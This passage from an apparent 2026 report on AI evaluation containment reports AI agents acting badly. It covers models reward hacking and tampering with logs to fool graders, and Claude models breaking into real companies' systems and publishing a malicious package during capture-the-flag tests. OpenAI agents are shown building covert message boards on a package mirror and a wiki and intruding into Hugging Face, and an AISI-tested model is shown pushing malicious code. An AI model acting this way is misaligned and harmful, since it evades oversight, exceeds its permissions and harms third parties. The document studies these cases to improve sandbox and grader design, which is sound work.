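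Each task also has a harder version, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but with the same shortcuts available. These are the shares of runs in which each model used one:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
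| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate was higher on the harder tasks for all 13 models. The rise for the two Claude 4.5 models is small enough to be chance, but a rise in every model is hard to dismiss as chance. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, which fits Thaman's explanation that models turn to a shortcut when an honest solution takes many steps. Finding no shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't take them on hard ones.

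Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, restricting what the agent could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The overall rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The 6.5% is higher than the average of the standard rates above, about 4.6%, so it presumably covers a wider mix of tasks. Protecting the boundary around the grader helped most, cutting exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could mostly do the work. However, no model in the experiment is newer than late 2025, and Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler gaps.

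### How much depends on the task

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed existing records of more recent models. Their largest set came from PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours on one graphics chip to train a small language model for one of six benchmarks. They had a language model judge whether each relevant action broke a rule. Training on test items and rerunning the same recipe with different random seeds to keep the highest score both counted as breaches.

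Ten of the 14 runs aimed at BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software functions, were flagged, compared with none of the 15 aimed at AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On each of the other four tasks, between 15% and 25% of runs were flagged. PostTrainBench's own auditors, who looked only for test items in the training data and for disallowed models, found cheating in 8 of the BFCL runs and none of the AIME runs.

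Shi and colleagues conclude that the task determines whether agents hack and the model determines how. The first claim seems a little too strong. On the tasks where any hacking occurred, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.1, so the model clearly also affects how often agents hack. Zero out of 15 is also compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 18%.

The gap between BFCL and AIME is much too wide to be luck, and other evidence supports this. Several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks. METR's rates reached 100% on particular RE-Bench problems, and EvilGenie's agents hard-coded at the highest rate on faulty problems. An average over a whole benchmark can hide these differences. It makes more sense to review graders task by task, and to suspect the task first when several models pass it in the same odd way.

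GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, wrote training data from the test items in 22 of their 24 instances of hacking. The GPT models seldom used the test items, and in three of their four instances they picked the luckiest rerun. Hiding the test items would therefore have stopped most of the hacking by the Chinese models but almost none of it by the GPT models.

### When the gap exists during training

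When a grader mistakenly accepts a cheated answer during training, the model is rewarded for cheating. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident and found that this kind of cheating had increased as the runs went on. It says most cheating involves finding answers on public websites or in version history.

The case of the copied software library shows how a grader can reward something other than the intended work. The task let the agent compare its own version's outputs with those of the hidden original. The agent needed an exploit to reach the original, but the copy earned the reward through an ordinary gap in the grading, because a perfect copy passes every comparison.

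OpenAI also found models trying to hide their cheating from the automated grader by tampering with their outputs or message logs. It reports that none of the observed attempts to alter tool-use records changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The models wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning and showed little sign of trying to fool human reviewers.

Other evidence links reinforcement learning to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning. Thaman recorded exploits in 13.9% of R1-Zero's runs and 0.6% of V3's. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats this only as strong evidence of an association. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research in which human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences.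 As o3's training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences.

An Anthropic study published in November 2025 suggests that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic trained a model by reinforcement learning in coding environments, and the model learned to reward hack. Rogero reports that it then became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. In one case, according to The Decoder, it produced a weakened version of a tool it was building to detect misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary chats, but not in programming work. This was an experiment, and Thaman notes that the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some evaluations, so the study doesn't show that every model rewarded for a few shortcuts will turn to sabotage.

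Anthropic's most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The model could still exploit a faulty grader, but doing so was no longer disobedient, and much less of the other misbehaviour followed. Nobody fully understands why this works, and Rogero cites later research that found gaps in the remedy. It also doesn't fix the grader, so a developer would still have to find and repair the fault. Punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning is riskier, because the model may learn to hack without writing about it.

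### Shortcuts that somebody wants

OpenAI points out that people often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to draw the line between efficiency and cheating during training. The two faulty KernelBench tasks show the difference. A kernel that returns 1/*n* for the mean of a softmax is right for every input, and a good engineer would write the same thing. Lange and colleagues count the removal of redundant operations as a form of cheating, and the result is worthless as a measure of skill at writing kernels, but the fault lies with the task. In the subtraction task, a kernel that always returns zero is right only for the inputs that the grader happened to try, and it fails on others, such as 3.

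Fresh inputs will separate those two cases, but they won't be enough for every task. The copied library works on any input, and the server in CVE-Bench did go offline. Both results were what the task asked for, even though the routes to them were not, so the grader would have to check the route too.

Most of the shortcuts here are clearly unwanted, since nobody wants invented accuracy figures or a timer that the model can adjust. OpenAI's difficulty is greatest with looked-up answers, which a user might welcome. Even there, the model's conduct sometimes removes the doubt. If an agent tampers with its message log so that the grader won't notice a looked-up flag, and states this aim in its reasoning, it did not think its evaluators wanted the shortcut.

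## Checking that the boundary exists

Repairing a grader does not close an open connection in the sandbox, so a reviewer also has to check that the boundary the designers describe exists. In four incidents between January and July 2026, Claude models went out through connections that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about, and broke into other people's systems.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

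The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Each prompt contained the false statement about internet access, and none listed the systems the model could attack. The incidents cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching the network would have had plenty of time to step in.

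The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then searched more widely, reached the internet and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It gained administrator access, changed the system's settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic missed this incident in its first search and found it in August.

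In the exercise given to Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one with a live web application. Evidently nobody had checked whether the invented name was taken. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target, then looked for anything else the company owned and found the real business. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked the same business in three other runs. It also found user accounts with names typical of a hacking exercise, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

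Claude Mythos 5's exercise included a document about a Python package that the fictional company's staff would install. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so anyone with internet access could claim the name. Mythos 5 claimed it and published a malicious package. To open the accounts it needed, it went as far as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which test new packages in isolation, so the harm was limited. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, provides some outside confirmation by reporting that a member of an online group that hunts for traces of AI agents had correctly identified the package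 on his own (Hakan, 2026).

The fourth model was an internal research model of about the same ability as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for it and mistook the real machines it found for other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

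### A sentence in place of a control

In all four exercises, the prompt described a closed network, but the network was open, as the news site btw.media pointed out.

The prompt's false claim that the network was closed may have been worse than saying nothing. It didn't block any traffic, and it gave the model a reason to treat every real system it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged in July that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it about the internet access. Believing the network was closed probably made the exercise designers less careful too. An invented company name and a nonexistent package are harmless in a closed network, so the designers had little reason to check either against the real world.

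Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular but does not explain which company was supposed to close the connection. Irregular built the environments and Anthropic supplied the prompts, so each may have assumed that the other had made sure they matched. Anthropic says that either company could have caught the problem by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and has since set requirements for its vendors. Taking full responsibility seems right for any developer in this position, because when two organisations share a control, both can easily neglect it.

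A careless check could still have missed most of these connections, because the models got out in different ways. Opus 4.7's environment had direct internet access, so trying to reach an outside site would have exposed the fault. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the task. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out through other machines in the exercise, which had their own internet access. In those cases, a reviewer who tested only the model's starting machine would probably have found it sealed. When the task is to break into other machines, those machines belong inside the boundary too, and the review has to cover what the model could reach from them.

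### Three developers and one vendor

Anthropic told Irregular about its first three incidents on July 27. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case, which OpenAI (2026) made public on August 4. OpenAI's models were also told that they had no internet access while working on capture-the-flag exercises, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One fictional target had a name that matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. The case resembles the Opus 4.7 incident so closely that the two developers' models may have attacked the same site, but neither company has named it.

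Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Meta confirmed a third case the same week, in which a Meta model compromised a real system during an Irregular test. A spokesperson for Irregular told Martin that the cases at the three developers came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Including the January incident that Anthropic found later, there are at least six known incidents at the three developers, all involving the same vendor.

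The true number may be higher. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients, saying only that its investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues". The spokesperson also stressed that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyber action. Martin points out that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the lengths Mythos 5 went to. Both can be true, because the model got out by a simple route and then acted persistently.

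Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view of their models. But three competitors that hire the same tester are exposed to the same mistakes, and none of them can see the others' transcripts. Judging by the dates, Anthropic's review seems to have revealed the problem to everyone. If any client had tested the network properly in January, it could have warned the rest six months earlier.

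METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

OpenAI's August statement also covers the AISI tests, whose designers provided internet access deliberately, so a check of the network would have found what they intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not. AISI has since stopped providing internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

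### An outbound connection during training

The problem can also arise without a vendor, or even a test, as it did in an earlier case involving ROME, an agent model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

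The team first suspected an ordinary misconfiguration or an intruder. When the alerts continued, the team compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a tunnel from a server to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining, though none of its tasks required either.

Many networks mainly block connections started from outside. Those rules do little against connections started from inside, so a containment review has to check outbound access separately. Unlike in the Irregular cases, ROME's developers also had a control outside the sandbox that monitored traffic and raised an alarm without relying on assumptions about what the agent was doing. The alarm did not identify the model as the source, so the team had to work that out from its own records. Their account is short, which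 makes it hard to judge why the agent behaved as it did.

### The dispute over blame

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to operations than to alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It had a reasonable argument for this. Anthropic had given its models false information, cybersecurity exercises often contain realistic details, and the models were doing what the task asked. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real target.

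By August 31 the conclusion had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited a failure of operational security and two alignment problems as causes. The September assessment identifies the alignment problems as recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and the biased reasoning about the simulation.

Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% of them during the incident. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, although that comparison covers only the stretch in which it was actively debating whether the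 system was real. Both models could evidently recognise real systems, but were much less likely to do so when it meant giving up on the task.

Anthropic also used resampling, which means editing a transcript at a chosen point and running the model again from there. The researchers added signs that the registry was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned that route in every rerun only when a line in the tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

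When a reminder that only the named systems were in scope was the last text in the model's context, 90% of the reruns stopped. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, only 40% did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Because these runs went on for hundreds or thousands of turns, a well-written prompt may not be enough to contain an agent.

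The Opus 4.7 case turned on permission. This model had recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic ran it again from points in the attack with four versions of the evidence:

| What the researchers changed | Reruns that acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Added a domain record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
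| Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read data. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented this attack, which supports the July view that the setup was at fault. But the model rarely mentioned permission unprompted. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had.

Resampling also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account, that the research model backed off after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. A model with a small chance of stopping at each stage may still stop eventually, but the original outcome looks more like luck than good judgement. The model did drop the task every time when the run included a working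 way to report that the environment had failed.

These experiments have limits. A rerun starts from a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, so the model may partly be continuing that pattern. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results. It searched the models' internals for hidden doubts about the simulation, but calls its findings only weakly suggestive.

The strongest defence of the models is that "this is a simulation" was usually the right answer during their training, where many environments are simulated. Anthropic accepts this but objects to the conclusion that any action is acceptable in a simulation. A model that can't reliably tell a simulation from a real system shouldn't take a harmful action based on a guess.

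Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

The two explanations are compatible. The open network made the break-ins possible, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. The models' behaviour explains why they continued for hours despite good reasons to stop. The open network matters more for a containment review, because a reviewer can close it before the run but can't count on the model to notice if it was left open. The models' behaviour is more worrying for the developer,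 because the same model may later work in places that have to be online.

### Anthropic's replication

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic recreated the situation in a test. It gave each model a capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within the permitted scope, on a realistic simulated internet. An AI auditor played the part of the surrounding world. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a second set of tests, it gave the models ordinary programming work and measured how often they tried to cross their sandbox boundary.

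| Model | Severely harmful action in the simulated exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored lower than the two new models. The programming tests are better evidence of progress across generations. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on those tests too, although its own chart shows Sonnet 4.6 scoring worse.

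Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear permissions. Anthropic also doesn't trust the results to rank models precisely, so the gap between the older Opus models and the newest ones may not mean much.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was a simulation. Like any simulated test of this kind, this one therefore cannot show what these newer models would do if they reached the same conclusion on the real internet, as Mythos 5 had done. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it was dealing with were bots or actors.

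A model's good behaviour in a test is open to the same doubt. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their follow-up work on the AISI case. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

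Anthropic also ran the newer models from decision points in the original transcripts. Both generally backed off more often than the models that had caused the incidents, but Opus 5 almost never backed off at the point where the research model had begun to approach its neighbours on the network.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which is assessing its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate October report by METR staff,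 relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

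## Checking what permitted services can carry

A network test finds connections that nobody meant to open, but most sandboxes also have a few that their designers opened on purpose. These let agents reach services for installing software, reading documentation or calling another model. A package server, for example, also stores files, serves many runs at once and fetches things from the internet, and an agent that can reach it may be able to use all of those abilities. A reviewer therefore has to ask what each permitted service lets an agent do, as well as what it is for.

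### Notes on a package mirror

The best-documented example is the package mirror that supplied OpenAI's agents with software in 2026. It ran on Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. The shared credential OpenAI issued let agents write files to the mirror as well as fetch packages, and agents in other runs could read those files.

The message board began with agents that couldn't get files they needed for their tasks. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to make the mirror fetch them. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the mirror. Four days later, an agent missing a protein database file reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 13, other agents were finding such notes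 and adding their own.

Agents could write the notes without exploiting a vulnerability, but the notes soon helped spread knowledge of one. By May 26, agents relying partly on information from the board had exploited a flaw that made the mirror send requests to the internet for them.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused a second permitted service, a web cache that gave some runs controlled access to internet content. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a small program there to relay their requests elsewhere. OpenAI had provided the cache for browsing, but it evidently also passed on requests that changed outside sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

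In early July, heavy use by agents took the mirror out of service, and responders found that agents had made themselves its administrators. The responders rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route to administrator rights. The rebuild also erased the message board, but two and a half days after the new server came online, the agents had another message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents could create folders on the mirror without logging in, so they wrote their messages in the folder names.

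The leaders of the July response had not understood how significant the notes were. They dealt with the break-in they knew about but left the mirror able to carry messages. Removing the credential blocked one way of writing to the mirror, but a reviewer would have needed to keep looking for others until nothing done in one run could change what another run saw.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between July 8 and July 13, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Some agents first realised that others were present when they noticed packages in the mirror's cache that other runs had fetched. Agents also found other places to leave messages on the same server, including descriptive fields attached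 to stored items. Requesting a page could also leave a trace that others could read. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the mirror went through the main board, so the other places mattered little in practice, but they show how many ways of writing a single service can offer.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Many were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. They reached the internet through the mirror and looked for help there. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

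According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores. OpenAI also gives weight to a simpler motive, looking for solutions online.

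The incident as a whole was not mundane. Its decisive steps relied on zero-days, and the agents found and combined several of them. But between those steps they used things that somebody had left open:

| Step | What the agents relied on | Mundane? |
|---|---|---|
| First message board, May | Shared credential that OpenAI had issued | Yes |
| Administrator rights on the mirror, June 26 | Shared credential and a zero-day | No |
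| Internet access through the mirror, July 8 | Zero-day | No |
| Second message board, July 8 | Folders that anyone could create without a login | Yes |
| Storage account at an unnamed company, July 9 | Password that somebody had leaked publicly | Yes, once online |
| Application on Modal, a cloud platform, July 9 | Entry point without a login, then a flaw in the customer's application | Partly |
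| Hugging Face user accounts, July 10 | 14 credentials exposed in a public dataset | Yes, once online |
| Hugging Face's production servers, July 11 | Two zero-days | No |
| The mirror's signing key, July 13 | Zero-day | No |
| Administrator rights on the mirror again, July 19 | Key material left in storage that anyone could read | Yes, for the later agents |

The leaked passwords were available to anyone on the internet, but these agents had no permitted way to reach it, so they needed an exploit before they could take the simple steps in the middle of the chain. In the last row, by contrast, agents using a different model regained administrator access without a zero-day, by using key material that earlier agents had stolen with one and left on the mirror. If responders don't clean up fully after one run, agents in the next can use what its exploit left behind as a simple bypass.

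The mundane steps also made the exploits more useful. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. If the mirror had carried nothing between runs, it would still have had its flaws, but each agent would have had to find them alone.

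These findings have some limitations. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They took no payment and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics who think an investigation on such terms can't be properly independent. But the two accounts agree on the basic facts about the mirror, which OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate.

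### Permission to read the web

OpenAI's agents also built a message board outside the company. In May and June 2026, agents doing web research were supposed to read websites without posting to them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* how they apparently posted anyway. OpenAI's filter allowed the type of request that browsers use to fetch a page and blocked most others. This prevents posting only if fetching a page can't change it, but some very old wiki software accepts edits through the same type of request.

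From late May, the agents used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki about programming, to swap answers to timed tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers who discovered this counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backup copies. Activity stopped on June 22, except for a short burst in early July. Nolan notes that OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it in September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites that agents had used.

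It is unclear how the agents settled on this wiki. Willison speculates that training may have taught the model where to look. OpenAI has made a related point about the mirror. The model behind most of the July activity was in training while the first message board was open, and OpenAI thinks that rewards for improvised communication during training probably made a second board more likely. An unintended channel in a training sandbox may therefore do harm long after it is closed.

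The wiki edits appear to have been a mundane bypass, since they used web access that OpenAI had granted and a long-standing quirk of the software. They also contaminated the task, because an agent that copied an answer from the board had not done the research. The filter could have worked only if every website followed the convention that the filter relied on. It is safer to give agents stored copies of pages, because their requests then never reach the live site. OpenAI now limits its high-risk workloads to stored copies, and allows other workloads to fetch live pages only case by case.

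### Internet access granted on purpose

The agents in AISI's July tests had much more freedom. Between July 25 and July 28, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are networks built to imitate real systems, to compare the ranges. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs, all through the internet connection that AISI had opened for downloading tools.

Most of them were part of one long effort by an agent running Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, invented people to vouch for the code, and contacted real people directly. A project maintainer refused the code. AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. These rates may not apply to other tests, because the numbers are small and a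 faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible without going out of scope.

One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. OpenAI's agents arrived at much the same arrangement, but on an internal server.

AISI is right that no agent escaped its sandbox. In AISI's own terms, host isolation held and its systems stayed safe, but it had chosen not to use network isolation, so the people the agents contacted were not protected. Commenting on the report in August, Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. Given that AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

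AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its mirror, saying that its controls reflected what it understood about the threat at the time. Both organisations had approved the service for weaker models and kept the approval when stronger ones arrived, so organisations should probably review permitted services again whenever the model changes, even if the sandbox stays the same.

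### What a sandbox reveals about its host

Permitted services can also carry information into a sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test earlier in 2026 in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to learn as much as it could about where it was and why it was there. At first it could reach only internal relays to the language models it needed, with no access to outside networks.

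The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and in certificates, the files that servers use to prove their identity. It used a username in the settings to find an employee's full name. A single request to a service returned more than a thousand names of models that AISI had trained for particular purposes, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research.

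Most of the leaked information was ordinary and appeared where it normally does. A certificate has to include the name of its server, and a service that offers many models often lists them. Such leaks are hard to spot in a review that looks for faults, because each service is working as it should.

These leaks are also hard to stop. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a relay to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed the relay and again identified the institute from certificates. The agent was told to look for this information, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would look unprompted.

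AISI warns that an agent might pass sensitive details to an outside service, notice a weak point it could exploit, or work out that it is in a test and behave differently, perhaps by deliberately performing badly. Removing every clue may not help, because a suspiciously empty environment can itself suggest a test. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the agents wrongly decided that real systems were part of a simulation. Disguising a test may make its results more informative, but a containment review can't rely on an agent correctly guessing whether it is being tested.

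A reviewer can still remove the most revealing details. For instance, the service could list only the model that the run needs, and account names could leave out people's real names. The reviewer could also ask whether a run that can see sensitive details needs a route to the outside.

### Realism and restriction

AISI gives two reasons for having allowed open internet access, and they justify different amounts of access. The first is that the agents needed to download tools, which requires only a short list of sites, or no connection at all if the evaluators install the tools beforehand. The second, a serious concern, is that a capable human attacker would have the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do.

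Human attackers target people who never agreed to take part, and evaluators have no right to do the same. They can simulate such attacks, as Anthropic did when it recreated its incidents, although the models may recognise the simulation. A simulated internet is therefore somewhat less realistic, but this seems acceptable for a test that invites a model to attack things.

A permissive test isn't fully realistic. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on models without the safeguards that its customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the harness and standing instructions from ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The July tests were therefore a fair way to estimate the most these models could do, but not a good way to predict how the released product behaves. Removing a model's safeguards also makes containment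 depend more on the sandbox, so a test of maximum ability needs a tighter boundary than an ordinary test.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. Some evaluations test how an agent handles the live web, and a sandbox that blocks a file the task depends on may lead the agent to look for a way around the block, as happened in May. AISI has decided that each evaluation must justify internet access, and is building finer controls for its cyber ranges. This looks like the right default because it allows access where the test needs it and requires somebody to say what the access is for.

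### Closing the extra uses

Giving each run its own credentials is probably the easiest fix. It lets investigators trace an action to a run and cut off one run without disturbing the rest. It would not have prevented the second message board, though, because creating folders required no credential. The mirror also has to reject anonymous requests, and its credentials should only let agents fetch packages.

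Shared writable storage is hard to remove because a cache stores whatever its users request. Evaluators can fill a mirror with approved packages in advance and refuse all other requests, or they can give each run its own cache and delete it afterwards. The first option breaks any task that needs a package missing from the mirror, and the second uses more storage and bandwidth. On July 20 OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed Artifactory from this environment.

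A rule that permits only approved destinations has to cover the services a sandbox can reach as well as the sandbox itself. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the mirror did. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from indirect internet access too, and enforces this with gateways and firewalls designed so that neither a workload nor a compromised service can change them. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, an advisory from Thailand's national cyber response team, recommends similar measures for organisations in general, including strong logins on anything that faces the internet and only the outbound connections they need.

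Approving a site gives an agent access to everything the site can do. Programmers use PyPI to download packages, but Mythos 5 could also publish one there. Hugging Face hosts datasets that account holders can write to, and OpenAI's agents used one to exchange instructions and results with the servers they had compromised. If a task needs only a site's contents, giving the agent a copy is safer.

The list of permitted services can also fail. Willison describes how one of the wiki agents told the others how to pass off a different destination as a cloud storage address. OpenAI's filter seems to have trusted a whole family of these addresses by name. A filter should check where the traffic actually goes, using settings that the agent cannot edit.

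## Checking that the task can be solved as intended

An agent that can finish its task honestly has little reason to test the filters around it. If a file it needs is missing or its target has gone offline, the only routes left are ones the evaluators didn't intend. Checking that each task has a working solution therefore helps with containment as well as scoring. The evidence for this is fairly strong, although models differ greatly in how they respond to impossible tasks, and some take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved.

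### The unsolved tasks in ExploitGym

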